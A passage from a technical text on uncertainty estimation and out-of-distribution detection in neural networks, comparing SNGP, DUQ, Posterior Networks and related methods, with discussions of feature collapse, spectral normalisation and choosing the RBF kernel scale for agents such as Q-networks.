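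A = τ · I + sum over training examples of p(1 − p) · φ(x) φ(x)ᵀ

variance(x) = φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x)

Here p is the predicted probability for the training example, and τ limits how uncertain the weights are before any data. Each example adds to the matrix A, so repeated examples lower the variance, but the size of A doesn't depend on the number of examples. When the network predicts numbers with a fixed noise level, the factor p(1 − p) becomes a constant.

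In a classifier, this factor gives ambiguous examples the most weight. It is 0.25 for an example with p = 0.5 and 0.0099 for one with p = 0.99, about a 25th as much. Clear-cut examples get less weight because the variance concerns the logit, and seeing the expected label on such an example reveals little about whether its logit should be 5 or 8.

SNGP lowers the confidence of a prediction with variance v by dividing its logits by √(1 + πv/8). A two-class prediction of 98% falls to 96% when v = 1 and to 85% when v = 10. Far from the data, the logits should also return to 0, which makes the classes equally probable. Another method is to draw many random sets of logits and average the resulting probabilities. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, found that drawing a thousand sets added about 7% to the running time of a ResNet-50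 image network, far less than running a second network.

SNGP normally computes the matrix A during the last pass over the training data, but an agent that keeps learning has no last pass. For endless streams of data, Liu and colleagues suggest a moving average, in which each new batch replaces a small fraction of A. The matrix then reflects the recent mix of data but not the amount, so an agent that gathers ten times more experience of the same kind ends up with the same variance. SNGP therefore loses much of its advantage over DUQ.

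### Posterior Networks

A Posterior Network obtains a count of similar examples from an explicit probability density. An encoder maps each input to a short latent vector z, and a separate density model for each class estimates p(z | class). These models are normalising flows, which bend a simple distribution into a more complicated shape through invertible steps. Hofman and colleagues give the formula that turns the density into evidence for class c:

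α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z | c)

N_c is the number of training examples of the class, and N_c · p(z | c) is called a pseudo-count. The predicted probability of each class is its α divided by the total α over all classes. The epistemic uncertainty is the number of classes divided by that total.

Suppose a network has 5,000 training examples each of cats and dogs. The table shows its output for three inputs.

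| Input | Pseudo-count for cats | Pseudo-count for dogs | Probability of cat | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 100 | 0 | 99% | 0.02 |
| Familiar but ambiguous picture | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Far from both classes | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |

The last two rows have the same class probabilities but very different epistemic uncertainty, and DUQ cannot distinguish between them. Ten times as many cats with the same density would raise the first pseudo-count to 1,000 and lower the uncertainty to 0.002.

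Unlike real counts, pseudo-counts depend on the units of the latent space, because density does. If the encoder halves all distances in a six-dimensional latent space, every density rises by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. The typical cat's pseudo-count goes from 100 to 6,400 without any new data. In the 16 dimensions that Hofman and colleagues used for ImageNet, the factor is 65,536. Training rewards high evidence for the correct class, so it encourages this shrinking, although a second term in the loss favours less certain outputs. A Gaussian process has a related weakness, since shrinking the latent space increases the kernel similarity between unfamiliar inputs and the training data. However, its variance stays between 0 and the prior variance.

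### Why uncertainty should rise far from the data

The case for Gaussian-process layers as OOD detectors rests on a chain of four steps:

1. The new input is at least a distance r from every training input.
2. The feature extractor preserves distance, so the new input's features are at least L · r from all the training features, for some fixed L above 0.
3. The RBF kernel shrinks with distance, so every kernel value between the new input and the training data is at most exp(−(L · r)² / 2σ²).
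4. K and the noise do not depend on the new input. As its kernel values approach 0, so does the part of the variance that the data remove, and the variance returns to its starting value.

Steps 3 and 4 can be proved for an exact Gaussian process with a fixed feature extractor. The training data can reduce the variance at a test input by at most n · k² / noise variance, where n is the number of training examples and k is the largest kernel value between the test input and any of them. With 10,000 examples, a noise variance of 0.01 and a starting variance of 1, the variance stays at or above about 0.89 if all the training features are at least four kernel length scales from the test features. At five length scales, it stays above 0.9999. SNGP approximates the kernel with random Fourier features, so these guarantees hold only approximately for it.

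Step 2 takes the argument from latent space to input space, and there is no reason to believe it holds for an ordinary network. If the feature extractor gives an aeroplane the same features as a cat, the Gaussian process assigns it the same low variance. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of failure on the two-moons dataset. A network with a Gaussian-process layer but no constraint on its features was still most uncertain near the class boundary, and was confident in many places far from the data. SNGP therefore adds spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Its uncertainty on the same dataset resembled that of an exact Gaussian process.

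The size of L also matters. If L is 0.1, an input must be 50 kernel scales away in input space to be five away in latent space. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network cannot preserve distances perfectly when its features have fewer dimensions than the input, and that enforcing this too strictly would leave the network little freedom to learn.

Step 1 can fail too. In pixel distance, a picture of a dog on a lawn may be closer to a picture of a cat on the same lawn than two pictures of cats are to each other. A network could therefore preserve pixel distances perfectly and still place the dog picture near its training data. Distance between states is easier to interpret for a cart-pole agent, though it still depends on how cart position in metres is scaled relative to pole tilt in degrees.

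### SNGP in tests

In early tests, SNGP detected OOD inputs about as well as an ensemble of ten networks. Liu and colleagues first trained both on CIFAR-10. With photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs, SNGP had an AUROC of 0.960 and the ensemble 0.947. With CIFAR-100, which is more similar to the training data, SNGP had 0.902 and the ensemble 0.914. The researchers also trained a language model to sort chatbot requests into 150 services and tested whether it could recognise requests that fitted none of them. SNGP scored 0.969, the ensemble 0.964 and an ordinary network 0.897. An ensemble of ten SNGP models scored highest in all three tests, which suggests that the two approaches partly correct different errors.

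The 2026 comparison by Hofman and colleagues is much less favourable to SNGP. On CIFAR-10, SNGP scored 0.847 against CIFAR-100 and 0.884 against less similar images, lower than both DUQ and a plain softmax network. The table shows their results on ImageNet. The similar OOD images show objects from classes that are outside the training set but easy to confuse with those in it, and the dissimilar ones show textures, plants and animals. The last column instead gives a network's accuracy on the cases it still answers when it abstains on the most uncertain ones, averaged over all abstention rates. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian distribution to a network's weights after ordinary training.

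| Method | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, dissimilar images | Accuracy after declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.879 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.928 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.916 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |

The Posterior Network was barely better than guessing at detecting OOD images, and SNGP did worse than the softmax network in every column.

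The set-up may be part of the explanation. Hofman and colleagues started their ImageNet networks from weights others had trained without SNGP's constraint, then trained them for only 20 more passes over the data. But SNGP also trailed on CIFAR-10, where they trained the networks from scratch. The uncertainty scores differed too. Liu and colleagues used the probability of the most likely class, while Hofman and colleagues drew 100 sets of logits and measured how much the resulting predictions disagreed. The choice of score can have a large effect. When Hofman and colleagues counted only disagreements about the most likely class, SNGP's AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.847 to 0.563, and the ensemble's fell from 0.901 to 0.799.

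Mucsányi and colleagues also tested SNGP on ImageNet, using mildly corrupted photographs as the OOD inputs. They combined SNGP and two other methods with several output functions. None of the three best combinations used SNGP, and the best, which used a Laplace method, reached an AUROC of only 0.639. Mild corruption leaves the object recognisable, so the experiment tests detection of small image changes rather than new classes.

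*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports a clearer success in medical imaging. The study trained classifiers on images of white blood cells and of amyloid plaques, then tested them on other datasets. SNGP separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than a standard network did.

The most relevant test for a Q-network may be one in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, where Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods at predicting numbers from tables of data rather than from images. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the targets from random functions of a known kind, so they could calculate the correct uncertainty for every input. SNGP and another method based on Gaussian processes came closest to this correct uncertainty.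 Some of the random functions were drawn from Gaussian processes, which may have helped these two methods, but the others came from decision trees and neural networks.

With squared-error loss, the correct epistemic uncertainty in this test is the variance among the functions that still fit the data plus the squared gap between their average and the network's prediction. If the plausible values at some input have mean 10 and variance 4, and the network predicts 13, the epistemic uncertainty is 4 + 9 = 13. Wizgall and colleagues found that most methods tracked the variance better than the total. A Gaussian process's posterior variance leaves out the squared gap, so a Q-network with a Gaussian-process layer could give a wrong value with low uncertainty for a state the agent has visited many times.

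A model that predicts numbers well may still do poorly on some tasks with numerical inputs. SNGP failed the active-learning test on the same dataset of handwritten letters as DUQ, averaging 29% accuracy when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty.

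## Feature collapse and how it is countered

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same latent features. A kernel or Gaussian process applied to these features cannot reliably separate the inputs. The term comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, which introduced DUQ.

DUQ's loss depends only on where the network maps the training inputs, so it doesn't prevent the network from mapping other inputs to the same places. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with two round clusters of points on a plane, one for each class. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, because position along that line was enough to separate the clusters. As a result, it mapped a point far from both clusters onto one of them.

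The training objective of deep kernel learning encourages collapse because, once the model fits the data, training mainly reduces the determinant of the kernel matrix. For two inputs with kernel value k and negligible noise, the determinant is 1 − k², which is 0.99 when k is 0.1 and 0.02 when k is 0.99. Moving features together therefore improves the objective even when it doesn't improve the predictions. Losses designed for OOD detection can also cause collapse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found two types of collapse in networks trained with LogitNorm, which rescales the logits to a fixed length.

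### A variable that does not affect the label

The DUQ paper gives an example with two input variables, x₁ and x₂. In the training data, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from rare random flips, so the most accurate classifier uses x₁ and ignores x₂. That classifier treats the input (1, 1000) like any other input with x₁ = 1, even though its x₂ value is far outside the training data.

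Suppose the network's only feature is x₁. The centroid of the positive class is then about 0.8, the average of the positive x₁ values. With σ = 0.3, the familiarity score of (1, 1000) is 0.80, the same as for (1, 0). If the network also kept x₂ as a feature, the score of (1, 1000) would be practically zero.

If x₂ is a medical reading, an alarm is reasonable. A value 1,000 standard deviations from the mean could come from a broken instrument or from an illness that no patient in the training data had. The link between x₁ and the label might not hold for such a patient, and we can't check this from the training data because x₂ was never far from 0.

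If x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, an unusual value doesn't make the prediction from x₁ any worse, so an alarm would be a mistake. Such mistakes would be common in a system with many irrelevant inputs. With 1,000 independent inputs of this kind, at least one is more than three standard deviations from its mean in 93% of ordinary cases.

The training data are identical in both versions, so they can't be used to tell the versions apart. The paper describes raising an alarm as the more natural default. If the designer knows that some difference is irrelevant, the paper recommends building that knowledge into the network, as convolutional layers do for an object's position in a picture.

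### Two states with the same value

A Q-network can merge states in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a simulator and earns a reward only when it reaches its target. In one state, it is ten steps from the target in a plain corridor. In another, it is also ten steps away but beside an open stairwell, where an invisible barrier blocks it just as a wall does in the corridor. Every action has the same value in both states, so the Q-network can give them the same features without losing accuracy.

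A real building has no barrier, but the stairwell has the same features as the corridor, so its familiarity score is close to 1. This can happen even if the robot never saw a stairwell in training. A kernel count would also be misleading, because it would count every visit to the corridor as a visit to the stairwell.

The network computes action values from the features, so it must give two states different features if even one action has a different value in them. If the robot could fall in the simulator and lost reward for falling, the network would therefore give the corridor and the stairwell different features. The features may still omit differences that the reward leaves out or that had no consequences during training.

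### The two-sided gradient penalty

DUQ's defence against collapse is its gradient penalty. The penalty uses the gradient of the summed kernel values, which measures how fast the sum changes as the input changes:

two-sided penalty = w · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

one-sided penalty = w · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)

Here w is the weight of the penalty in the loss. The table shows both penalties for w = 1.

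| Length of the gradient | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

The one-sided penalty only stops the output from changing too fast. A constant function has a gradient of 0 and incurs no penalty, even though giving every input the same output is the most extreme collapse possible. The two-sided penalty also applies to gradients that are too small. On the two-moons dataset, DUQ assigned high confidence to areas far from the data when trained with no penalty or with the one-sided penalty. With the two-sided penalty, it assigned high confidence only to the two crescents where the data lie.

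The DUQ paper calls its explanation of this success "speculative", acknowledging that collapse should still be mathematically possible and that why the penalty works is not fully understood. The sum of the kernel values is a single number, so its gradient at any input points in one direction, and the penalty has no effect on sensitivity at right angles to that direction. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which leaves 3,071 other directions. In the two-variable example, the sum could depend on x₁ alone, with a gradient of length 1. The penalty would then be zero even though x₂ had no effect on the sum.

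More direct versions, such as penalising the gradient of the features themselves, require the gradients of many outputs at once, which take a lot of computation. Random estimates of these gradients take less computation but proved too noisy on larger datasets.

The penalty made a large difference for networks trained on CIFAR-10 when the OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

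| Method | AUROC | Seconds per pass through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.861 | 27 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.927 | 103 |
| Softmax network | 0.906 | 21 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.933 | 105 |

Without the penalty, DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network, so replacing the output layer with kernels was not enough by itself. Adding the penalty brought DUQ close to the ensemble, but it removed nearly all of DUQ's advantage in training time and lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%.

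The penalty helped much less on the easier task of telling clothes from handwritten digits. A weight of 0.05 raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but a weight of 0.5, the value used for CIFAR-10, lowered it to 0.932. The authors suspect that the penalty matters more on CIFAR-10 because its classes are more varied, so the network has more variation to collapse. They chose the weight for CIFAR-10 without any OOD data, by checking how well the familiarity score separated right from wrong answers on held-out photographs.

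### Spectral normalisation and residual connections

SNGP and DUE use spectral normalisation, a cheaper method. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* states the aim as a bi-Lipschitz condition on the feature extractor h:

L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ U · ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound, with L above 0, rules out collapse. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input, such as noise in a few pixels, from moving the features far.

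Both bounds come from the structure of a residual network, whose blocks add a correction to their input instead of replacing it: h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose the correction g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α, with α below 1. The corrections for two inputs can then cancel at most a share α of the distance between them:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖

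In the two-variable example, (1, 1000) and (1, 0) are 1,000 apart, and with α = 0.5 their features are still at least 500 apart after one block. Without the added copy of the input, limiting the stretch would permit a constant function, just as the one-sided penalty does.

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, the procedure estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the matrix down to that limit. With c = 2 and a norm of 8, for example, it divides every weight by 4. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so limiting the matrix's norm also limits how much the layer can stretch distances. The estimate takes only a few matrix multiplications. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 107 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for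 DUE and 103 for an ordinary network with the same architecture.

The guarantee weakens with depth because the bounds multiply across blocks. With α = 0.5, ten blocks have a lower bound of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and an upper bound of about 58. An input must be about 5,000 kernel scales from the training data in input space to guarantee a distance of five in latent space. This is the worst case, and a trained network may preserve distances much better.

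The method preserves x₂ whatever it represents, so it would raise an alarm in both versions of the planet-temperature example.

In an early test of the method, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep-kernel models on CIFAR-10 and measured how well they detected images of house numbers as out-of-distribution. With the constraint, both models reached an AUROC of about 0.96. Without it, one scored 0.876 and the other scored 0.498, which is no better than guessing. However, the unconstrained models also used an older type of network, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

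*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) added spectral normalisation and a residual connection to an otherwise unchanged network. The network was trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the OOD inputs were house numbers. The AUROC of an ensemble whose members share all but the last layer rose from 0.544 to 0.628. The gain was smaller when the OOD inputs were the other five CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that used no labels got no useful benefit. It still ranked house numbers as more familiar than the training classes, and on the other five classes it rose only to chance. So the constraint helps, but probably less than the first results suggested.

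### Why the guarantee fails for images

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, pointed out that the bi-Lipschitz argument does not apply to the networks people use. They proved that no function can be bi-Lipschitz if its output has fewer dimensions than its input. DUE turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph into 640 features, so it must collapse some differences between photographs.

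A simple example is a network whose only feature is the sum of its two inputs. Raising one input and lowering the other by any equal amount leaves that feature unchanged. In a more complicated network of this kind, the directions that leave the features unchanged depend on the input, but they always exist. A thousand steps of length 0.001, each along such a direction, can move the input a distance of about 1 while changing the features by only about 0.001.

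The second gap between theory and practice concerns the limit c. The guarantee requires c to be below 1, but most users choose a value between 3 and 6 (DUE uses 3) because it gives better results. Values this large remove the lower bound.

Smith and colleagues offer another explanation of why the method works. Image networks shrink their inputs by dropping pixels, for instance by keeping every second column. A pattern of alternating black and white columns then becomes plain black or plain white, indistinguishable from a blank image. Coarse patterns, such as a dark half next to a light half, remain. They proved that, under certain conditions, residual blocks with a limit below 1 preserve differences between images at this coarse level.

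Their experiments support the conclusion for ordinary pictures, with no violations on three image datasets when the limits were below 1. But on the clothing pictures, the crucial condition also held for 86% to 100% of the data, depending on the block, in networks without spectral normalisation. Ordinary residual networks may therefore already preserve most coarse differences, which would help explain why normalisation adds little in some comparisons.

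By contrast, a deliberate search found images far from the original with nearly the same features. It started from an image and repeatedly took small random steps, removing from each step the part that would change the features. Adding filters that removed fine detail after every block prevented these coarse collapses but greatly reduced accuracy. A process that optimises inputs against a familiarity score may find the same blind spots.

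How much feature collapse matters for an agent depends on its observations. A network that maps the cart-pole's four numbers to 64 features does not have to reduce the number of dimensions. A network that processes a robot's camera images can lose fine details, such as a thin wire across the robot's path.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how well these uncertainty scores separate a network's wrong predictions from its correct ones. They corrupted photographs with noise, blur and other distortions at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel in simulated driving scenes and varied the daylight and rain. The table gives the AUROC for both tests. The dropout method runs one network several times with random units switched off.

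| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not train |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.467 |

SNGP was the only single-pass method that performed as well as the softmax network on both tests. DDU relies on feature density, and it did worse than guessing on the driving scenes. The authors attribute the difference to SNGP's use of its predictions as well as its features. Features also carry information unrelated to whether the answer is right.

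The familiarity scores in DUQ and DDU are arguably not meant to find errors, since a blurred cat can be unfamiliar and still easy to recognise. Both methods did well at OOD detection in the same study, and Gillis and Trappenberg still rate them in the top tier for this, despite the weaker results of Hofman and colleagues. This distinction is less help to someone running an agent, who mainly wants to know whether the next action is a mistake.

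Postels and colleagues also found that a stronger constraint does not reliably give better uncertainty estimates. They trained DUQ on handwritten digits with various penalty weights and tested it on rotated digits. The correlation between the weight and the quality of the estimates was −0.83, so a heavier penalty usually made them worse. They suspect the cause is measuring straight-line distance between pixel values.

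They suggest preserving information instead of distance. One method, MIR, adds a second branch to the network and trains it to reconstruct the input from the features. In the same test, its correlation was +0.76. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) likewise argues that distance constraints do not explicitly preserve what is particular to each input, and that spectral normalisation works only with residual layers. Training the delivery robot's network to reconstruct its input would encourage the features to represent the stairwell. However, if the stairwell filled only a few pixels, leaving it out would barely increase the reconstruction error.

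Reversible networks go further by making the input exactly recoverable. The DUQ paper reports good results with them on the two-moons dataset, but on larger images they did not achieve both high accuracy and good uncertainty estimates, and they needed a great deal of memory. Reversibility also does not guarantee useful distances, because a reversible network could shrink x₂ a millionfold, which would place (1, 1000) almost exactly on (1, 0).

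### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues object more generally that a feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, when the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. They argue that no adjustment to the distance measure can fix this mismatch.

To find out how much information the features contain, researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector has no access to OOD images in advance, so this classifier's result serves as an estimate of the best that any feature-based method could achieve. When the OOD images resembled the training classes, its AUROC was below 0.95 even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. The AUROC improved only slowly with network size.

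Real detectors did considerably worse than this, mostly because of irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a new class differs from the familiar ones by three standard deviations in just one of them. A detector using only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.97, but one using the distance across all 512 would have an AUROC of about 0.58, because random variation in the other 511 would obscure the difference.

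In experiments on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions in latent space raised the AUROC of a standard distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the OOD images, and the best directions for one set of OOD images made detection worse on others.

Spectral normalisation and reconstruction make a network keep more of its input, so it loses fewer important differences. But it also keeps more irrelevant details, such as planet temperatures, and each one adds noise to the distance.

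Even a perfect density estimate would not solve the problem. Density depends on the choice of coordinates, and it also leaves out how common an input is among OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a density estimate supplies only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and OOD inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density detector gives −3 a higher OOD score than 2 because −3 is rarer among familiar inputs. But −3 is even rarer among OOD inputs, so the ratio there is only 0.0003, compared with 7.4 at 2.

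The numerator is usually unknown, which weakens this argument. Someone who cannot say what unfamiliar inputs will look like can rely on little except their distance from familiar ones. The experiments show that collapse is common, but they used networks without a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation, so they do not test how well these methods prevent it.

Another option is to train on examples of what the detector should catch. The robot's designer could add an output that predicts whether a drop is nearby, which would force the features to represent stairwells. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea by training a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for everything else. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like the classes it had learned.

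## The scale of the RBF kernel

The kernel scale σ determines how far apart two inputs can be before an RBF kernel treats them as different. DUQ uses the distance D, which is the squared distance to a centroid averaged over the coordinates. An input with D = 0.02 has a kernel value of 0.02 when σ is 0.05, 0.37 when σ is 0.1 and 0.96 when σ is 0.5. The same input can therefore look new or familiar depending on the σ that the designer chooses.

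The effect of changing σ depends on the method and on when the change is made. In a trained DUQ network, a new σ changes the scores but not their order. During training, σ affects which features the network learns. In a method that adds up kernel values over many stored points, σ can also change which of two inputs counts as more familiar.

### Thresholds and bonuses in a trained network

Suppose the features are fixed and all classes share one σ. Changing the scale from σ to σ′ raises every kernel value to the same power:

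K′ = K^((σ/σ′)²)

Halving σ raises each kernel value to the fourth power, which turns 0.37 into 0.02. Larger values stay larger, so changing σ on a trained DUQ network doesn't affect its predicted classes, its ranking of inputs by familiarity or its AUROC.

Changing σ changes which inputs a fixed alarm threshold flags. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1. Most CIFAR-10 test images scored close to 1, while images of house numbers had scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Flagging every input that scores below 0.5 would therefore flag about half of the house numbers. With the same features, this threshold would flag 84% of them at σ = 0.05 but only 6% at σ = 0.2. The AUROC is 0.927 in all three cases. A threshold set to flag 5% of held-out familiar inputs avoids this problem because it changes with σ and so flags the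 same inputs at each value.

*OT-DETECT* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a detector for attacks on computer-controlled equipment. At each fixed threshold, a larger kernel scale slowed detection but reduced false alarms. That detector compares two kernel density estimates, so σ affects more than the threshold. If the kernel is too wide, the estimates become hard to tell apart.

Exploration bonuses depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. The table shows a bonus of 1 − K for three states.

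| D | Bonus at σ = 0.05 | Bonus at σ = 0.1 | Bonus at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

At σ = 0.05, the agent has almost no reason to prefer the last state to the middle one. At σ = 0.5, the last state's bonus is about eight times as large as the middle state's. Multiplying all the bonuses by a constant can't undo this difference, because it leaves their ratios unchanged.

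The ranking of inputs can change if each class has its own σ. Suppose one input has D = 0.02 to the cat centroid and another has D = 0.05 to the dog centroid. With σ = 0.1 for both classes, the scores are 0.37 and 0.08. If σ is 0.2 for dogs, the second score rises to 0.54 and the order reverses. Even with a shared σ, DUQ can learn the equivalent of a separate σ for each class, since doubling a class's matrix and centroid has the same effect as halving σ for that class.

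### How σ affects training

As σ increases, DUQ's training shifts from mostly pulling each class together to mostly pushing the classes apart. The loss that pulls features towards the correct centroid is D / 2σ². For an input with D = 0.02, it is 4 at σ = 0.05, 1 at σ = 0.1 and 0.04 at σ = 0.5. The loss that pushes features away from wrong centroids grows with σ. For a wrong centroid at D = 0.08, it is only 0.02 at σ = 0.1 but 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

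In principle, the network could cancel out the choice of σ. A network with σ = 0.5 gives exactly the same scores as one with σ = 0.1 if its class matrices and centroids are five times as large. In practice, training may not reach the scale needed, because it starts from weights and centroids of a particular size, penalizes large weights and stops after a set number of passes through the data. The learning rate also limits how quickly the features can grow. This may be why Kotelevskii and colleagues had to balance σ against the learning rate to train DUQ on larger image collections.

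### When σ reverses the ranking

A kernel count adds up the kernel values between an input and all past inputs. Suppose state A has one neighbour at distance 0.1, and state B has ten at distance 0.5.

| σ | Kernel count of A | Kernel count of B | More familiar state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.00004 | A |
| 1 | 1.0 | 8.8 | B |

The order of A and B switches at a σ of about 0.23. Either order can be right, depending on how much the agent's experience at distance 0.5 applies to its present state. A is more familiar if little of that experience applies, but if almost all of it does, B is more familiar because ten visits count for more than one. The largest kernel value, by contrast, ranks A above B at every σ.

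Ranking A and B by a Gaussian process's posterior variance can also give opposite results at different scales, depending on the noise. Suppose B's ten neighbours are all at the same point and the noise variance is 1. At σ = 0.1, the variance is 0.82 for A and 1.00 for B, so A is more familiar. At σ = 1, it is 0.50 for A and 0.29 for B, so B is more familiar. With a noise variance of 0.01, A has the lower variance at both scales, because one precise measurement nearby reduces the variance almost as much as several would.

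A wide kernel can make a gap in the data look more familiar than the data. Suppose half the data lie at 0 on a line and half at 10. At σ = 1, the average kernel value is 0.50 at position 0 and 0.000004 at position 5, where there are no data. At σ = 5, it is 0.57 at position 0 and 0.61 at position 5.

A very wide kernel is approximately 1 − distance² / 2σ², so the sum of kernel values over the data ranks inputs by their average squared distance to the data. This gives the same ranking as distance from the data's mean. With a very narrow kernel, the nearest neighbour dominates the sum, so the ranking mostly follows the distance to that neighbour.

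*Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) describes how the kernel values lose all useful information about the data at both extremes of σ. As σ approaches 0, every input becomes similar only to itself, and as σ grows without limit, all kernel values approach 1.

### Choosing σ by accuracy

DUQ's developers chose σ by validation accuracy, the share of correct answers on held-out familiar data. On the clothing pictures, they tried values up to 1 with the gradient penalty switched off, and σ = 0.1 gave the highest accuracy over five runs. On CIFAR-10, they tried values from 0.05 to 1 and again chose 0.1. They say this method works well in practice but may not find the best σ for OOD detection.

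The two-moons dataset shows how the method can fail, because accuracy there did not depend on σ and so could not have guided the choice. But the researchers needed a σ between 0.05 and 0.5 to get a good picture of the uncertainty, and they used 0.3. Some of the picture's dependence on σ may come from the colouring, which shows the size of the scores and not just their order.

Another option is to tune on a stand-in for the unknown OOD data. The DUQ researchers did this for the weight of the gradient penalty, choosing the value that best separated clothes from a third dataset, NotMNIST. The same value also best separated clothes from handwritten digits. They warn that this result may not carry over to other datasets, and that some cases, such as a new disease in a medical scan, have no reasonable stand-in.

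### Choosing σ by marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a Gaussian process assigns to the measured values y before seeing them. The usual procedure picks the σ that maximises its logarithm:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + noise · I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + noise · I) + constant

The first term rewards a kernel that fits the measured values, and the second penalises a kernel flexible enough to fit almost any values.

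The σ this method chooses depends on how quickly the measured values change from one input to the next. Suppose a Gaussian process with a prior variance of 1 is fitted to values measured at two states a distance of 1 apart, with negligible noise. If both values are 1, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as σ grows, so the best kernel is infinitely wide. If the values are 1 and −1, the best σ is 0, even though the agent has visited the same two states.

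A large region of states with similar values would favour a wide kernel. The posterior variance could then be low in parts of the region that the agent has never visited, including any that contain a hazard. Low variance there may be reasonable for predicting values but not for detecting unfamiliar states.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, found a similar conflict when they compared an RBF kernel with a periodic one, which assumes that a pattern repeats. On data with a repeating pattern, the periodic kernel had the higher log marginal likelihood (−23.5 against −27.6) and about half the test error. But because it extended the pattern indefinitely, its uncertainty did not reflect where the data were, whereas the RBF kernel's uncertainty rose away from the data. The model with the better marginal likelihood can therefore be worse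 for OOD detection, although this experiment compared types of kernel rather than values of σ.

### The median heuristic and Silverman's rule

The median heuristic sets σ from the typical distance between data points. Garreau and colleagues define it as

σ = √(H / 2), where H is the median of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over all pairs of data points

Some researchers use √H instead. For two points at the median distance, the RBF kernel is 0.37 with the first formula and 0.61 with √H. The heuristic keeps σ away from the useless extremes, but it doesn't optimise anything. Garreau and colleagues describe it as a common first choice where no principled method is available. Where cross-validation is possible, researchers often use the heuristic only to choose the range of values to try.

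The heuristic can easily make the kernel too wide for OOD detection. The data points at 1, 2 and 6 from the earlier example have pairwise distances of 1, 4 and 5. The median distance is 4, so H = 16 and σ = 2.83.

| Position | Sum of kernel values at σ = 1 | Sum of kernel values at σ = 2.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.77 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.39 |

With the median heuristic, position 4, in the middle of the gap, looks more familiar than position 6, which is a data point. A dataset with many classes has the same problem. With ten equally large classes, about 90% of pairs contain points from different classes, so the median reflects the distance between classes instead of the spread within them.

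Silverman's rule is meant for estimating a probability density. In one dimension, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives it as

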